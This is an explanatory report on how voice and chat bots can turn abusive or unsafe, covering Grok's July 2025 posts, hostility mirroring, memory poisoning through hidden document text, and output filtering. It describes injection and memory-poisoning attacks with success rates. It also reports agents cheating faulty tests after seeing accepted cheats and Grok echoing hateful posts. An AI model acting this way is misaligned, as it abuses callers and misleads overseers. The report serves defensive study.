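How an operator writes a bot's character may also affect how consistently the bot keeps to it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites experiments from 2024 in which copies of GPT-3.5 talked to each other and kept to some assigned personalities more consistently than others. In another experiment, instructions that encouraged debate made the characters less stable. A bot told to argue with customers about refunds could have the same problem, although none of these experiments involved customers.

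### Whether newer models last longer

FoloToy responded to its critics partly by saying that it now used a better model. OpenAI has said that GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, holds up better in long conversations than its predecessors. This is plausible, since OpenAI had publicly admitted the weakness and had good reason to work on it.

There is little independent evidence either way. Kumma's improvement fits the claim, but the bear may not have been running GPT-5.1, and its maker had also strengthened the other safeguards. The failures of 2026 don't disprove the claim. WSB-TV reports that the Alilo rabbit's box lists its model as GPT-4o-mini, which is older than GPT-5. Cross's complaint about "glitchy guardrails that deteriorate the longer you talk to them", reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, was about products on sale in late 2026, not the best models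 available by then.

The product a customer uses matters more to them than the best model available. A company may keep using a cheap, old model long after the model's maker has released a safer one, and FoloToy's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to find out which model a product uses.

The Turkish company Elaves told AFP that its language-teaching toy limits the length of conversations and resets them regularly to prevent drift. In the 2025 tests, Miko 3's poor memory had a similar effect by accident, but it also meant the robot could not remember a child's favourite colour from one prompt to the next.

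An operator can measure how conversation length affects its own bot by asking the same provocative question in a new call and after 20, 50 and 100 turns of ordinary conversation. The wording would stay identical so that the user's persistence doesn't affect the result. If the true rate of bad replies were 1 percent in new calls and 5 percent in long ones, the operator would need roughly 300 calls of each length to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Five long calls without a bad reply would be very weak evidence that the rate is low.

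## Grok copies the tone of hostile posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted abusive public replies on the social network X. xAI blamed the bot's instructions, which included one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok replied in writing, but an operator could easily give a voice bot the same instruction, because matching a customer's manner sounds like good service.

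### Sixteen hours in July

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post to get a reply. According to xAI's statement, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 changed the software that feeds the bot and added old instructions to its context. The language model stayed the same. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 pm the next day, which fits the 16 hours reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

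Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Grok also allegedly insulted Turkey's president and his late mother. eWeek reports that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and that a court restricted access to Grok's content.

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three of the added lines, which Willison (2025) quotes in full:

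- Grok should be blunt, even at the risk of offending those who value political correctness.
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- Grok should reply just like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already says.

xAI said the second line made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. It also said the lines reinforced any leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. By this account, Grok took over the content of the posts as well as their tone.

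Outsiders can't fully check xAI's explanation. The company published no failure rates from its experiments, and it blamed the three lines together, so the effect of the tone line alone is unknown. xAI had also changed Grok's published system prompt days earlier. Czopek dates that change to the July 4 weekend, while a programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) dates it to Monday, July 7. The new version included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them.

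xAI did not list that permission among the causes. But The Decoder reports that it disappeared from the prompt for Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, although the prompt for the newer Grok 4 contained a version of it. Both changes may have contributed.

Some evidence supports xAI's claim that the added text was old. The text included an order to be "extremely skeptical", which also appears in the prompts described in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

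xAI said it tests each new model before connecting it to X. Such tests could not catch this fault, because it came from other software. An operator also needs to test the complete context that the model receives once every part of the system has added its text.

### Why the instruction was so harmful

Hostile posts can lead a model to imitate them even without an instruction. Normally, the system prompt and safety training both push the model towards courtesy. Grok's tone instruction instead pushed it to match the post. An abusive reply to an abusive post therefore followed the operator's instructions, and little except the safety training still worked against it.

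The posts did not need to contain a command, because xAI had already given Grok one. A classifier that looks for planted instructions is not designed to flag a post that is merely hateful. Still, some users exploited the weakness. xAI said it disabled the bot because of growing abusive use, and Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

Web search later brought the abuse back into Grok's context. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then added an instruction not to base replies on what earlier versions of Grok had said.

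### A swearing caller on the parcel line

If the parcel company tells its bot to match the caller's tone and a man asks, "Where's my bloody parcel?", the bot could answer that it's still at the bloody depot. He might even laugh. But if he then calls the bot useless, it would have to respond with contempt to follow the same instruction. By then, the bot's first swearword is also in the context as another example to imitate.

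A simple model shows how this can escalate. Let r_k be the rudeness of the caller's kth turn, and let the bot reply with m times that rudeness. The caller, still annoyed about the parcel, then speaks one point more rudely than the bot just did:

r_(k+1) = m × r_k + 1

The table starts with a caller at 4 points. The numbers are invented.

| How closely the bot matches | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
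|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (m = 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway (m = 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Fully (m = 1) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The caller's rudeness settles at 1 / (1 − m) for any m below 1, which is 2 points for halfway matching, but keeps rising with full matching. Real callers are less predictable, and some get angrier at a bot that stays calm. But the last row resembles the human parking disputes in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, where people roughly matched each other's rudeness and the overall level rose.

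In the chain design, the bot would often misjudge the tone it was matching. In a transcript, a caller who swears after dropping the phone may look like one who is swearing at the bot.

A speech-to-speech model can detect a speaker's tone, and an angry tone may itself change the reply. *RoleBreak* (2026) tested a role-playing speech model with the same words in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices. The model's safety score varied by 4.5 points and was highest for happy speech, while the score for emotion in its own voice varied by only 0.5. An operator who listens for an angry-sounding bot could therefore miss a change in what the bot says.

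Hostile speech will enter the context regularly, but it is hard to say how often. In the poll sponsored by Parloa, the voice-agent vendor, 17 percent of respondents said they had sworn at least once to get past an automated agent, which is little help in estimating how many calls include swearing.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) estimates that 0.9 percent of user turns in 777,453 English conversations from 2023 mistreated the model. The conversations came from a site where people test and compare models, and the estimate includes attempts to break the model's rules. The researchers warn against applying it to ordinary services.

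### Do models answer rudeness with rudeness?

The answer seems to depend on whether the model is playing a person in an argument or an assistant talking to a customer.

Models that simulate people often copy hostility. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 pairs of Reddit-style discussions. The discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first participant to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. The other participants were told to be engaged users, with no mention of hostility. A hostile first participant raised the others' average toxicity by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they could see the whole discussion, and by 0.17 when they could see only the message they were answering.

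Some messages were much more abusive than the average. When the whole discussion was visible, the most toxic 5 percent of the other participants' messages scored about 0.93 or higher. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting toxic messages in the transcript cut the rise in toxicity from 0.13 to 0.03.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found something similar when models imitated real social media users. Without examples of a user's past tweets, the models wrote few toxic replies. When given those tweets, Gemini wrote replies that clustered around the most toxic ones.

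The parking-dispute experiment also asked ChatGPT to play a person. In one exchange, the real passenger said "Excuse me" and politely asked someone to move, but in ChatGPT's version, the passenger told him to get a grip. OpenAI told Euronews that the study used GPT-4o, which is no longer available (Desmarais, 2026, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*).

Models acting as assistants seem less likely to copy hostility, though the evidence is more limited. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites a 2025 experiment by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT 4.0 engaged less with artificially rude prompts than with polite ones, but wasn't clearly rude in return.

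Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, used OpenAI's GPT models to build bots to encourage better behaviour in Reddit users who had recently posted toxic comments. Before the launch, team members posed as difficult users to check that the bots behaved appropriately. The most common fault was that the bots acted too much alike. The experiment ran in 2023 and 2024 with 893 participants, and about 21 percent of the conversations included some hostility.

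*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) is weaker evidence. GPT-4 answered 52 questions, each worded three ways, one exchange at a time. In the results, 11.5 percent of its answers were negative for both the negative and the neutral wording, though the summary of the results gives about 14 percent for the negative wording. The negative questions were sceptical but contained no insults, and an answer counted as negative if it disagreed, however politely.

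*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test, in which eight models worked on harmless tasks in July 2026 while a simulated user grew more abusive over five turns. Each model had 48 of these conversations. The table shows how five of the models responded to the last turn.

| Model | Ended the conversation with no way back | Did some work on the task | Objected to the user's tone |
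|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 92% | 75% |

Grok 4.5, a year newer than the model in the July episode, kept working on the task more often than any of the others. But Guey and colleagues did not score rudeness, so a model could insult the user and still count as working. They have published the replies, so other researchers could check them for rudeness. They also used no system prompt, and an operator's instruction to match the user's tone might change the results considerably.

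The table shows another risk for a phone line. The bot may end the call without insulting anyone, leaving the caller still not knowing where the parcel is. It may also stay on the line but give worse help. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, found that impolite prompts lowered the average quality of replies across five models, though the effect varied by model and language.

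The difference between playing a person and acting as an assistant may also help explain Grok's behaviour. The third line that xAI blamed told Grok to reply "just like a human", which moves the model towards playing a person, the role in which it copies hostility most readily. Many operators want their voice bots to sound human, but they can ask for natural speech without asking the bot to react to an insult as a person would.

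### Copying behaviour that others accept

Recent models also copy misconduct without being told to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The experiments measured cheating on programming tasks and did not test speech.

Each task included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted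 cheat.

Vaid suggests two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the example may show the agent a method that works. The second explanation probably matters less for abuse, because a model has already seen plenty of insults in its training data. Cheating also helps an agent pass its test, whereas insulting a caller doesn't help a phone bot do its job. The effect on speech could therefore be much weaker.

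The first explanation fits Grok better, because the instruction to reflect a post's tone implied that the tone was acceptable. On a phone line, a voice bot might also treat an insult as acceptable if it stays in the history without objection.

Labelling a bad example as unacceptable may not be enough. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. If speech works the same way, an operator who catches an abusive reply should remove it from the context before the next turn.

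### How far a bot should match its caller

There are good reasons to adapt to a caller. Someone in a hurry wants short answers, and a Spanish speaker may want the bot to speak Spanish. Politeness also varies between cultures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained mainly on English tend to follow the direct norms of English speakers, so a bot with one fixed manner may seem rude to some callers. It says models with memory and more information about each user should adapt better, but that there is little evidence of this yet.

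Developers of speech models also have an incentive to encourage tone matching. The benchmark *ParaS2S* (2025) gives its top mark to replies that reflect the user's speaking style, such as by using trendy slang with a young person. But it does not reward copying every emotion. Replies should comfort a sad user and reassure a sarcastic one.

The drawback of matching a caller's tone is that callers gain influence over how the company's bot speaks, and other people may too. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds, so a bot told to match "the caller" could also match a delivery note written in a caller's voice.

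A sensible compromise is to let the caller influence the language, pace, formality and length of replies, but never whether the bot swears, mocks or insults. The system prompt should name these features separately, because a general word like "tone" covers all of them. Even a limit on swearing needs testing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes ChatGPT using the f-word in a friendly chat in August 2026, after the columnist had said nothing stronger than "God damn". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a bot matching a user's manner can go further than the user did.

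The evidence supports using a calm, polite bot with angry callers. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites a study in which politeness was the most persuasive chatbot style and caused the least anger. In Foote and colleagues' experiment, the share of hostile conversations fell as low as 11 percent with some of the bots' approaches.

A calm reply can still go wrong. An AI judge in *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) found "Calm down buddy" patronising as a reply to an angry user and preferred a soft apology. Yet Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to turn hostile just after the model had apologised. The apology may not have caused the hostility, since models often apologise after a mistake that could itself have annoyed the user. But more than half of the genuine apologies they checked only deflected the request, and a caller with a missing parcel will probably care more about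 where it is than about an apology.

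## False entries in a bot's long-term memory

If a bot has no long-term memory, a quarrel or a planted sentence usually stops affecting it when the caller hangs up. Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, as the parcel company's bot did when it recorded that a customer prefers afternoon deliveries. A false or hostile note can affect calls months later, when nobody on the line knows where it came from.

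Research on poisoned memory has mostly measured failures other than abuse, such as false preferences, unauthorised actions and mixed-up medical records. The main exception is Wang and colleagues, who measured hostile language between simulated forum users. Nobody appears to have tested whether a poisoned memory makes a phone bot abuse customers.

### How a bot writes and uses its notes

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for text to enter an AI agent's long-term memory:

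- A user, or some text the agent is reading, tells it to save something, and it does.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The software condenses the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends, and saves the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

A phone bot would probably save memories through a standing instruction to record useful facts, a summary at the end of each call, or both. With either method, text can enter memory without anyone commanding the bot to save it. Attackers can also repeat a statement to make it more likely to appear in the summary, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. An angry caller who repeats an accusation six times might do the same by accident.

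On the next call, the software adds notes to the context alongside everything else. It can load all of them, run a similarity search like those used for documents, or use a second model to pick the relevant ones.

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context. Dash and colleagues point out that a memory attack needs just one successful write, because the system retrieves the entry later. Current systems also have no robust way to track where an entry came from, so the model treats it as trusted knowledge. If the parcel company deletes a hostile delivery note, anything the bot saved from it stays in its memory.

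The researchers attacked two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with an average success rate of about 50 percent. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

### Private notes and shared notes

If each customer has separate notes, an attacker has to get text into one customer's file, and only that customer would hear the result. The man with a grudge could phone the parcel company and pretend to be the woman he wants to harass, or hope that the bot saves something from his delivery note to her file while she is on the line.

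A false entry can affect other users when they share the bot's memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) examines a health-records agent whose memory is shared by all staff, because one doctor's questions can help the agent answer another's. Any regular user can therefore plant an entry that changes the answers colleagues receive. A parcel company might similarly share memory across calls so that its bot learns which explanations of customs charges callers understand. One caller's words could then influence what the bot tells thousands of other callers.

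A bot can also reveal one user's private notes to another by mistake. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which a system searched one shared pool of entries and returned another user's. Splitting the pool by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after the search each blocked the leak.

Some designs share only part of the memory between users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) separates reusable experience from each user's preferences, but still calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. This separation protects privacy better than it prevents abuse. For example, a bot might store a note that callers who ask twice about compensation are usually lying. The note would look like reusable experience and contain no personal data, so it could be shared and make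 the bot insult every caller who asks twice.

### False memories planted through a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the most detailed measurements. In the paper's attack, a user asks an assistant about a document, and hidden text in the document makes the assistant save a false memory about the user. The attacker cannot see the stored memories and takes no part in later conversations.

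The researchers paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, court cases and emails. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal life, such as a preferred brand of food mixer or a conviction for identity theft. The other 200 were meant to change how an agent used its tools. To write the planted text, the researchers had a model propose wordings and criticise its failed attempts until they had a template that worked with many documents and memories.

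GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about users when the attack used this template. An earlier attack, which disguised the memory as a user review, succeeded only 4.2 percent of the time, so the high rate depends on a carefully developed attack.

It also depends on the assistant choosing what to save. When a separate program took notes on the conversation, the rate fell to 75 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 64 to 14 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planted claim is then saved only if it appears in the assistant's reply and the note-taking program selects it. A phone bot that writes up each call afterwards would work in much the same way.

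The researchers also tried the attack by hand on public websites, where it worked in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose cases that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that the attack carries over to real products, but not how often it would work in general.

The next tests used new conversations, without the original document. When the conversation was related to the false memory, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved it 90 to 95 percent of the time, and once retrieved, it influenced the assistant 42 to 85 percent of the time. In unrelated conversations, the rates were 3 to 8 percent for retrieval and 0 to 6 percent for influence.

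*Hidden in Memory* reports that agents using tools on related tasks took the attacker's intended action 60 to 89 percent of the time when they retrieved an injected memory. The conference abstract gives this range as a share of successful injections, but the full paper calculates it only for memories that had already reached the model's context.

None of the planted memories was meant to make the assistant abusive. A false note that a customer enjoys being mocked might be more dangerous than one about mixers, because it concerns the bot's manner and could seem relevant to any call. Some of the false personal facts could also hurt people even if the bot is polite. If a bot's memory falsely lists a caller as a convicted identity thief, the bot may treat her with suspicion when she asks to change an address. False personal facts were the hardest kind of memory to plant when the assistant managed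 its own memory, but once in the context they influenced 23 to 54 percent of the test conversations, depending on the model.

### Why a high write rate does not settle the risk

A false memory has to pass through three stages before it affects a later conversation:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that the system retrieves an entry it has saved. The table applies the formula to four models from *Hidden in Memory*. The false memories are about users, and the later conversations are on a related subject.

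| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false memory and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer than two-thirds, but their overall risk is about the same because Claude was more easily influenced by the memories it retrieved. Gemini saved fewer than either GPT model but had the highest overall risk. These overall risks are approximate because they are products of rates measured on different sets of cases. The study's own combined estimates for related conversations range from 41 to 74 percent across six models.

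In unrelated conversations, the estimated risk for GPT-5.5 is 0.998 × 0.06 × 0 = 0. The last factor is zero because the memory influenced none of the 100 test conversations, but the true rate of influence could still be a percent or two.

Sunil and colleagues found an even wider gap between accepting false text and acting on it. They tried to make their health-records agent answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack worked 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. When they gave the agent six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to 7 percent on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama, even though Llama still accepted almost every poisoned instruction.

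This protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten entries at a time instead of three. The attack then worked 27 percent of the time on Llama and 38 percent on GPT-4o-mini. The experiment involved only one pair of patients, so the exact rates mean little, but it makes sense that a false note has less influence alongside genuine ones.

The formula covers a single later conversation, whereas an entry may remain in memory for hundreds. Suppose a hostile note has a 30 percent chance of getting into the parcel bot's memory, the bot retrieves it on 20 percent of later calls, and it causes abuse on 10 percent of those. The risk on one later call is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6 percent. Once the note is in memory, however, every later call carries a 2 percent risk, so the chance of at least one abusive call in the next n calls is

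P(at least one) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.98^n)

A customer who calls five more times has about a 3 percent chance of hearing abuse. If the note is in a shared memory that serves 10,000 calls a day, the chance that at least one caller hears abuse is almost 30 percent, and in that case about 200 callers would hear it on the first day. These invented rates probably exaggerate the danger of shared memory, since a note about one person should seem relevant to few other callers. But a low risk per call is much less reassuring when thousands of callers share the same notes.

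### Hostile calls and harmless-looking summaries

A hostile conversation can also affect later behaviour through a politely worded summary. Wang and colleagues showed this in another version of their simulated Reddit discussions, which again had either a hostile or a constructive start. This time, the other participants saw only a running summary and the message they were answering.

A standard toxicity classifier scored every summary below 0.5, its threshold for toxic text on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. But the messages that followed averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one, a gap of 0.140. Some of that gap came from the hostile message, which participants could still see. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097.

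The researchers call this memory laundering. A summary might contain no offensive language but record that a discussion has become heated, which primes the next participant to expect a fight.

Cleaning the finished summaries only reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, because the classifier found few of them toxic enough to rewrite. Rewriting the hostile messages before the software summarised them reduced it to 0.0006. This may have worked better partly because the next participant no longer saw the original insult.

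These were forum users simulated with GPT-4o-mini, and a bot instructed to be courteous might react less. The gap also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 0.015 even without any cleaning. Still, the same could happen on a phone line. If a man swears at a parcel company's bot over a lost package, the software might record that he was aggressive and disputed the company's account. No search for swear words would catch that note, and the bot may be cold or defensive from the start of his next call, even if he is calm.

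An operator could remove insults from the transcript before the software summarizes it. The operator could also limit the notes to what the caller wanted and what the company did about it, because the bot rarely needs a record of the caller's mood on earlier calls.

### When "toxic" means careless

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary conversations can change an agent's stored notes and instructions without any attacker. They use "toxic" to mean that the agent becomes less careful. It may stop asking for confirmation, use more powerful tools by default or skip safety checks. They did not measure abusive speech.

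Their benchmark has 350 settings, made from seven scenarios, five kinds of assistance, two languages and five versions of each conversation. Only one of the five versions contains no attack, so the finding about ordinary conversations comes from 70 settings. The other 280 add one planted instruction to the same conversations. The researchers ran every setting three times with each of four models on OpenClaw.

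After each conversation, they compared the agent's memory and instruction files with the earlier versions. They rated the severity of each changed file from 0 to 3 for each of the three kinds of carelessness. They then multiplied the average of the three ratings by a weight for the file's importance and added up the files' scores. For example, a change to the main memory file (weight 3) with severities of 2, 1 and 0 scores 3 × (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 3. A change to the user's profile (weight 2) with a severity of 1 for each kind adds 2, for a total of 5.

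| Model | Ordinary conversation | Worst version with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary conversations can do nearly as much damage as attacks. But each attacked version also contains the whole ordinary conversation, so the table mainly shows that one planted instruction added little to the score.

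GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations to fit the scenarios, one of which is the gradual erosion of confirmation, so they were not a random sample of daily life. When the researchers built 50 conversations from real chat logs instead, the scores were lower, though still above zero for every model. The score measures what the agent wrote in its files, and the study did not test whether the agent later acted on those changes.

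The cause Xu and colleagues describe, an agent saving a one-time request as a permanent rule, could still affect how a bot speaks. If a caller in a hurry tells the parcel bot to skip the pleasantries, the bot may record that she prefers blunt answers. It might then be curt with her when she calls later about flowers for a funeral.

Their defence, StateGuard, uses other models to check every change after a conversation and undo the risky ones. The best version cut the average score to 0.14 or less for all four models and cost less than half a cent per conversation. However, it also undid between 49 and 61 percent of the harmless changes, so a bot with this defence would often lose details such as a customer's preference for afternoon deliveries.

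Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of undoing them automatically. This could work on a phone line if the bot asked at most one short question at the end of a call. It would not help if the caller were an impostor.

### Checking notes before the bot saves them

The simplest defence is a system prompt instruction not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a plain version hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 95 percent of the false memories about users. A version refined by an automated search cut this to 1 percent. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, the rate rose from 1 to 15 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 65 percent for Kimi K2.6.

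When the models resisted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction, while the others nearly always ignored it silently. On a phone line, staying silent spares the caller a confusing warning, but the hostile text stays in the record and may work next time, so the bot should report it to the operator's staff.

Sunil and colleagues tried giving each possible entry a trust score from 0 to 1. The score depended partly on a language model's assessment of whether the entry was safe and relevant, and partly on searches for known attack phrases. Entries with low scores did not enter memory, and the scores of older entries gradually fell. The researchers sent 101 poisoned requests to a health-records agent protected this way.

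With GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 entries and rejected them all, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it considered 151 entries and accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so checking the scores again at retrieval would have removed none of them. The researchers attribute these scores to the model's confidence in well-phrased falsehoods, and suggest comparing entries with a trusted database. The parcel company could do that for addresses and order numbers, but no database could confirm a claim that a customer likes to be teased.

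A check on each new entry can also miss false entries that become harmful only in combination, or only when a particular situation arises later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness with 1,227 test cases and ten models. Its false entries also included some that were harmful on their own.

Harmless notes can also accidentally cause harm in combination. One may record that a customer loves being asked about her dog, and another that the dog has died. Both are true and useful and would pass a check, but a bot that follows the first and overlooks the second will say something cruel. Similarly, an instruction to joke whenever a customer mentions her husband might look harmless, but a bot that follows it will joke when she calls to say that he has died.

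The table shows how often the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended answer, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful in combination | Harmful in a later situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each entry | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Sunil and colleagues' trust scores | 8% | 30% | 37% |
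| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Checks before saving helped with all three kinds, but they were much less effective against entries that became harmful later. The combined defence did best because it also checked entries when the agent retrieved them, and the models still answered about 94 percent of ordinary questions correctly. The false entries concerned facts, preferences, instructions and the state of a task, and the researchers scored wrong answers and actions rather than abuse.

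Text from tools and other agents corrupted the models' behaviour more often than text from users did. On a parcel line, the delivery record would reach the bot through a tool, so the company should be especially reluctant to let the bot save anything from that record.

Gao and colleagues also removed the false entries and asked the same questions again. Between 89 and 96 percent of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the kind of entry. Deletion therefore works well once someone finds the false entry, which is easier if the operator stores the date, call and source with every entry. The operator could also let customers hear their entries and delete any that are wrong. Customers could then at least discover an entry falsely saying that they have a conviction or like being insulted. Pulipaka and colleagues list deletion and review by users among the defences they have not yet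 tested.

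## Checking what the bot is about to say

Hostile text in the context can hurt a caller only through what the bot says or does next. An output filter can block or replace an abusive reply whether it was caused by a delivery note, a stored memory or the operator's own instructions. But on a phone line the filter has to decide within a fraction of a second, and even a low error rate produces many wrong decisions when there are many calls.

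### Where to put the check

An operator can check the caller's words, the text of a reply while the model is writing it, the finished text, or the audio.

| What the check examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's words | Insults and attempts to manipulate the bot, before the model answers | Hostile text from records, documents and memory |
| The finished text of the reply | Insults and threats anywhere in the reply | Tone of voice, and harmless spellings that sound obscene |
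| The text while the model writes it | The same insults, with a shorter wait | The same, and meanings that depend on words still to come |
| The audio | Words as the caller will hear them, and sounds that are not words | Tone of voice, unless someone has trained it to judge tone |

Checking the caller's words does not protect the woman waiting for her parcel, because she has said nothing wrong. It is more useful against callers who try to provoke the bot. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a check that reads the transcript of each turn before the model answers. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide to its voice toolkit, warns that in a speech-to-speech system the transcript of the caller's latest remark can arrive after the model has started replying. A developer who wants to check the remark first has to switch off automatic replies.

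A detector can avoid waiting for a transcript by judging the caller's audio directly. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe one that their company, Emvo, built on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. By their own figures, it takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor. They tested it on 947 recordings, 300 of them malicious. It missed seven of those and raised one false alarm, which gives an accuracy of 99.16 percent. (Their tables disagree on whether the miss rate at the default setting is 2.33 or 2.00 percent, a difference of one recording.)

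Real calls would be harder than these clips, which voice actors recorded in a studio, in English. The harmless clips included requests for a weather report or a timer. Four of the seven missed clips had background noise, which is common on phone calls, and the team did not test compressed telephone audio. With only one false alarm in 647 harmless clips, the true false-alarm rate is also uncertain and could easily be 0.5 percent.

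VoiceSHIELD-Small looks for attacks on the system, such as attempts to extract a password. An operator could train a similar detector on the bot's own speech, but nobody appears to have published one. Such a detector might miss a single insult in a long reply, because the design averages the sound over the whole recording, which favours lasting patterns over brief ones.

### Checking the second sentence while the first one plays

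The most thorough approach is to check the whole reply before playing any of it, but the caller hears silence during the wait. Checking one sentence at a time shortens that wait because models write much faster than people speak. Suppose a model writes about 37 words a second and the synthesiser speaks 2.5. A 15-word sentence then takes 15 / 37 = 0.4 seconds to write and 15 / 2.5 = 6 seconds to say. If the software holds back each sentence until a check has cleared it, only the first one keeps the caller waiting.

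In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for text chatbots. While the main model writes the next sentence, a smaller model judges the one just finished, along with the user's question and the rest of the reply so far. Each check took 36 milliseconds on average. The table applies that figure to a spoken reply of four 15-word sentences, ignoring the time the synthesiser needs. Times are in seconds from when the model starts writing.

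| Sentence | Text ready | Check finished | Starts playing | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 16.8 |

The second sentence could go through a five-second check without causing a pause. Checking the first sentence delays the reply, so a short opening helps. "Let me look that up" is ready in 0.14 seconds and takes two seconds to say, which is long enough to write and check a 15-word sentence. If the operator's staff have approved a fixed opening in advance, the software can play it without a check.

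Letting the model keep writing during each check reduces the delay. Yu and colleagues simulated replies averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a reply, compared with 36 milliseconds when the model kept writing at speeds of up to 160 tokens (roughly 120 words) a second.

### How well guard models judge unfinished replies

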